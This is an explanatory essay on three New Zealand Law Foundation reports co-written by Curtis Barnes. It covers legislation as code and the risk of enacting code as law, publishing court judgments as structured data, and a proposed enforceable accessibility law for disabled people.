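The next three reports with Barnes's name on them are about faults in how the law itself works. The New Zealand Law Foundation funded all three, which appeared between December 2020 and September 2021.

### Three uses of code in lawmaking

Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes wrote *Legislation as Code for New Zealand*, published in March 2021, with a grant of $101,521. The project seems to have started with Barraclough's concern that agencies would automate one particular reading of a statute, which is the origin he gives in *Work and study*, an account of his own career.

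People use "legislation as code" for three different practices. The most modest is to code a rule while drafting it, to test it. Policy staff, legal drafters and programmers work on the rule together, and coding it exposes gaps because a computer cannot run an incomplete instruction. Parliament still passes an ordinary written Act. New Zealand officials pioneered this method, which they called "Better Rules".

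In Law School Policy Review's *LSPR's Panel Discussion on 'Rules as Code'* (2025), Matthew Waddington, who drafts legislation in Jersey, gave an example of a fault that coding a law might catch. A British Act on anti-social behaviour sets conditions for issuing a notice against someone, then lists grounds of appeal that do not match those conditions. Coding can also expose faults in how officials apply a law. According to the UNSW Allens Hub, an Australian research centre, test cases in New Zealand revealed clear inconsistencies between some laws as enacted and the policy as implemented.

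A government can also publish a coded model alongside the finished Act, so that agencies and software companies do not each have to write their own. The text of the Act remains the law. Digital.govt.nz's *What is Better Rules* reports that several New Zealand services have used coded legislation, including SmartStart, which helps new parents.

The third practice is for Parliament to enact the code itself as law. Only a minority in the field want this, according to the Jersey Legislative Drafting Office. Most would give the coded version no more legal force than any other official explanation. Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes agreed with the majority, and their main warning was against enacting code as law. They thought models could improve public services and access to justice, provided that the code stayed subordinate to written law.

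### How an eligibility rule becomes a constitutional problem

Suppose an Act offers a payment to any claimant aged 18 or over. A programmer can express this rule in one line, but the code must specify the date on which to check the claimant's age. If the Act doesn't mention a date, the programmer has to pick one. Ana applies at 17 and turns 18 before the agency decides her claim. If the programmer picked the date of application, the software rejects her claim.

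If the code is only a model, Ana can go to court and argue that the Act means the date of the decision. If she wins, the agency has to correct its software. But if Parliament enacted the code, the programmer's choice is the law, and the judge has no separate text to compare it with.

This is why the authors saw a constitutional risk. According to the New Zealand Law Foundation, they thought enacting code would undermine the separation of powers and the role of the judiciary, and give the executive too much power. The last point makes sense if officials write and maintain code that few MPs can read. Diver adds in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies* that self-executing code takes effect without anyone interpreting it first, whereas written law leaves room to argue about what a rule should mean in a particular case.

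The three authors rejected the idea that coding could safely be limited to rules that need no interpretation, because they did not believe any such rules exist in ordinary language. In a test case published during the project, Barraclough discussed at length whether "a claimant" and "the claimant" in one Act had to be the same person.

The blogger gauntlet173, who replied to the test case in *10 Questions and Answers about Rules as Code*, thought this worry was misplaced because every reading of a law is an interpretation, including the correct one. Officials already act on interpretations they choose, sometimes without noticing that the law is ambiguous, so code only has to do no worse than they do. It might well do better, because a computer can easily check all 1,024 combinations of a rule that depends on ten yes-or-no facts, which no lawyer has time to do.

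This is a good defence of coded models, but the problem of scale is more serious than it suggests. An official who misreads the age rule may get a few claims wrong, while software with the same mistake refuses everyone in Ana's position. The argument also doesn't justify enacting code, because people can challenge an official's reading only if there is a text to appeal to.

The Conversation's *Rules as Code will let computers apply laws and regulations* asks who would be liable if a tool wrongly told someone that they could not get a welfare payment. Some New Zealand statutes already let agencies make decisions with "automated electronic systems". On a closely related question, the 2021 report called for Parliament to give more guidance on how to judge whether such a system is reasonably reliable, including whether its interpretation of the law is legally sound.

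### The Resource Management Act and the internet filter

The Law Foundation's announcement opens confusingly. It warns against enacting code, then says the authors wanted the Resource Management Act 1991 and a bill on internet filtering "drafted in computer code". The recommendations described further down are much narrower.

The Resource Management Act governs permission to use land and other natural resources. The authors expected that New Zealand would want computers to process as much of each application as possible, so they recommended redrafting the Act with the Better Rules method. The method uses code to test and improve the drafting, not to replace the Act.

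The filtering bill proposed a compulsory nationwide filter to block objectionable material. Barnes and his co-authors were mostly critical of it. They said it let government agencies decide too much about how the "electronic system" would work. Nobody had yet written the procedures for review and appeal, so the public could not examine them. A filter's decisions take effect at once, whatever the Act says, so being able to challenge them is especially important. This criticism fits better with wanting fuller written rules than with wanting the bill in code.

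### Coded law since 2021

The report also recommended a "sandbox" where government, academics, companies and civil society groups could build coded models in public. Barraclough and Fraser took this up in *The Digital Legal Systems Lab* (2023), which sought funding, staff and a formal structure. The proposal gives their contact details but not Barnes's. It describes Inland Revenue, the tax department, as a pioneer in coding its legislation into reusable rules, which the department uses for automated tax assessments. It is unconfirmed whether the lab opened in the form they proposed.

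Barraclough and Fraser later coded the reporting requirements in New Zealand's Drinking Water Quality Assurance Rules. The requirements were fairly prescriptive, but Fraser told the 2025 panel that people still had to use judgement to resolve contradictions in them. The finished model came with a record of every interpretive decision. A similar record for the age rule would show Ana where someone had chosen the date.

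The panel disagreed about how far to take the method. Barraclough preferred to limit it to small, tightly defined areas, and thought that drafting statutes like code would make them too long. Waddington wanted to use coding for all new law, but only to help people follow its structure, without assigning meanings to words that the law leaves undefined. Neither wanted to automate everything in a statute.

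The three authors' 2021 position has since gained international backing. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) proposes that governments publish official coded versions of their laws while the written text stays legally binding. The code would keep matters of discretion visible instead of silently turning them into fixed rules. The OECD names New Zealand among the countries that have explored the idea.

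### Who controls New Zealand case law

*Judgments as Data*, which received a grant of $79,126, appeared on 8 December 2020. The New Zealand Law Foundation lists Andrew Easterbrook and William Parry of OpenLaw NZ as investigators alongside Barraclough, Barnes and Forster. Hagen (2019), in *New technology aids access to justice*, calls Barraclough the lead researcher.

Court decisions and legislation are the two main sources of New Zealand law. Judgments have no copyright, but the official law reports do. A commercial publisher produces the reports under the direction of the New Zealand Council of Law Reporting, which has had a statutory monopoly on publishing them since 1938. The Council's members include judges, the Attorney-General and the Law Society. When the New Zealand Law Foundation announced the report, Barnes said that in many cases the government was "paying a commercial entity for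 access to its own work product".

The researchers found free access through Ministry of Justice websites patchy and unreliable. Some tribunals sent people to the New Zealand Legal Information Institute, which was also free but received no government money and depended on an Australian organisation's technology.

### What publication as data would involve

A computer can't pick out the judge, the statute and the result in a PDF judgment, as a human reader can, unless someone labels them. The report recommended adding these labels, called metadata, along with invisible formatting. Judges could write as they always had, and their judgments would look the same in court.

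The main benefit would be that researchers could study thousands of cases at once. For a 2015 report on accident compensation, Forster and Barraclough analysed more than 500 decisions. They found that injured people had trouble getting access to the law, lawyers and evidence, and often felt unheard. The new project used about 7,000 judgments from the Accident Compensation Corporation to build a prototype. Barraclough later wrote only that the team had "attempted" similar analyses with algorithms, which suggests that the results were modest.

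Labels could also help with suppression orders, which forbid publishing a name or other details of a case. News organisations and online platforms may not know that an order exists. The authors thought that judgments in data form could support an electronic register of suppressed cases and information, which had already been proposed.

This would help only people who have an order. Someone whose medical history appears in an injury judgment may have no order, and better data would make that history easier to find. That is a serious objection to releasing judgments in bulk, and a pilot would need to test it.

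Barnes accepted that there were reasonable concerns about relying solely on artificial intelligence to analyse judgments in certain contexts, but said they "should not be overstated". The authors thought their system was the best way to manage such concerns. The argument is fair, since consistent labels would give people something to check the software's answers against.

*Judgments as Bulk Data* (2023), an article not specific to New Zealand, describes judgments as either jurisprudence or facts. It argues that these two views do not really conflict, which should make wider release easier. But judgments are an incomplete set of facts. The District Courts handle about 200,000 matters a year, according to Courts of New Zealand, and publish only a selection of their decisions. Barraclough notes that the independent reviewers who hear accident compensation disputes before they reach court do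 not routinely publish their decisions. An analysis of published judgments would therefore miss many people who gave up or settled early. The report proposes starting with a pilot in a lower-level tribunal, which would fill a little of this gap.

It is unconfirmed whether any tribunal has run the pilot. The judiciary consulted on a digital strategy for courts and tribunals in September 2022, and Courts of New Zealand's *Reports* now lists the final version. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice runs a free searchable database of senior court decisions but withholds some. According to OpenLaw NZ's *Mission statement*, the charity converts PDFs from the ministry's websites into data, work the report wanted done at the source.

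In the draft of the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Long-term Insights Briefing* (2025), the Secretary for Justice wrote of the court system, "We don't have perfect data about what's going on in it." *The data gap* (2025), an article about ethnicity in civil cases, described plans for a more manual review of a limited set of Auckland High Court cases. Better formatting would not have removed the need for that work if nobody had recorded the parties' ethnicity.

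### A legal framework for accessibility

*Making New Zealand Accessible* (Forster, Barraclough and Barnes, 29 September 2021) aims to design legislation that would identify and remove the barriers that disable people. The report has little to do with technology, and Forster led it, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's *Rethinking Disability Legislation* (2021). Barraclough writes that he played a core role in the design "alongside Warren Forster and Curtis Barnes". Barnes therefore helped to design the framework as well as write about it, but there is no source showing which parts were his.

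The Access Alliance is a coalition of disabled people's organisations, advocacy groups and service providers. The team turned the coalition's demands into formal policy that the government's legislative drafters could use, drawing on the United Nations disability convention and te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Māori text of New Zealand's founding treaty.

*Designing an effective legislative framework for accessibility* (Forster, Barraclough and Barnes, 2021) proposes a key role for disabled people in finding and removing barriers, according to the authors' summary. Anyone who might have to remove a barrier would get a chance to comment. If wheelchair users reported that steps kept them out of local shops, for instance, shopkeepers could explain what a ramp would involve. Barraclough describes the legislation as enforceable, so the shopkeepers could not ignore the result.

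The Access Alliance asked the government to adopt the framework on the day it came out. Ministers preferred a gentler "progressive approach" under enabling legislation, proposed in the Ministry of Social Development's 2021 Cabinet paper *Accelerating accessibility in New Zealand*. The Accessibility for New Zealanders Bill followed in 2022. In its disclosure statement for the bill, the New Zealand Government (2022) listed the report as relevant but said it "did not directly inform" the policy.

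Critics quoted in Scoop's *Call From Disabled People For Accessibility Bill To Go Back* objected that the bill relied on an advisory committee whose recommendations the government did not have to carry out. They wanted an independent public body to set and enforce minimum standards.

Cost is the main argument on the other side. *Inclusive and accessible environment in NZ*, from the building research organisation BRANZ, reports a survey of 61 construction professionals who knew little about inclusive design and were reluctant to pay for it. A right to comment would let such people raise the expense early, but someone would still have to pay it. Their reluctance is also a reason to doubt that voluntary measures would achieve much. BRANZ calls New Zealand's existing accessibility law outdated, vague and minimally enforced.

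In June 2026 the Access Matters campaign, which published *Accessibility Legislation*, was still calling for enforceable standards and an independent regulator. It had also written its own bill, the *Draft Accessible Aotearoa New Zealand Bill*. The bill's introduction states that organisations have no obligation to become accessible and that the accessibility guidance available to them is not mandatory.
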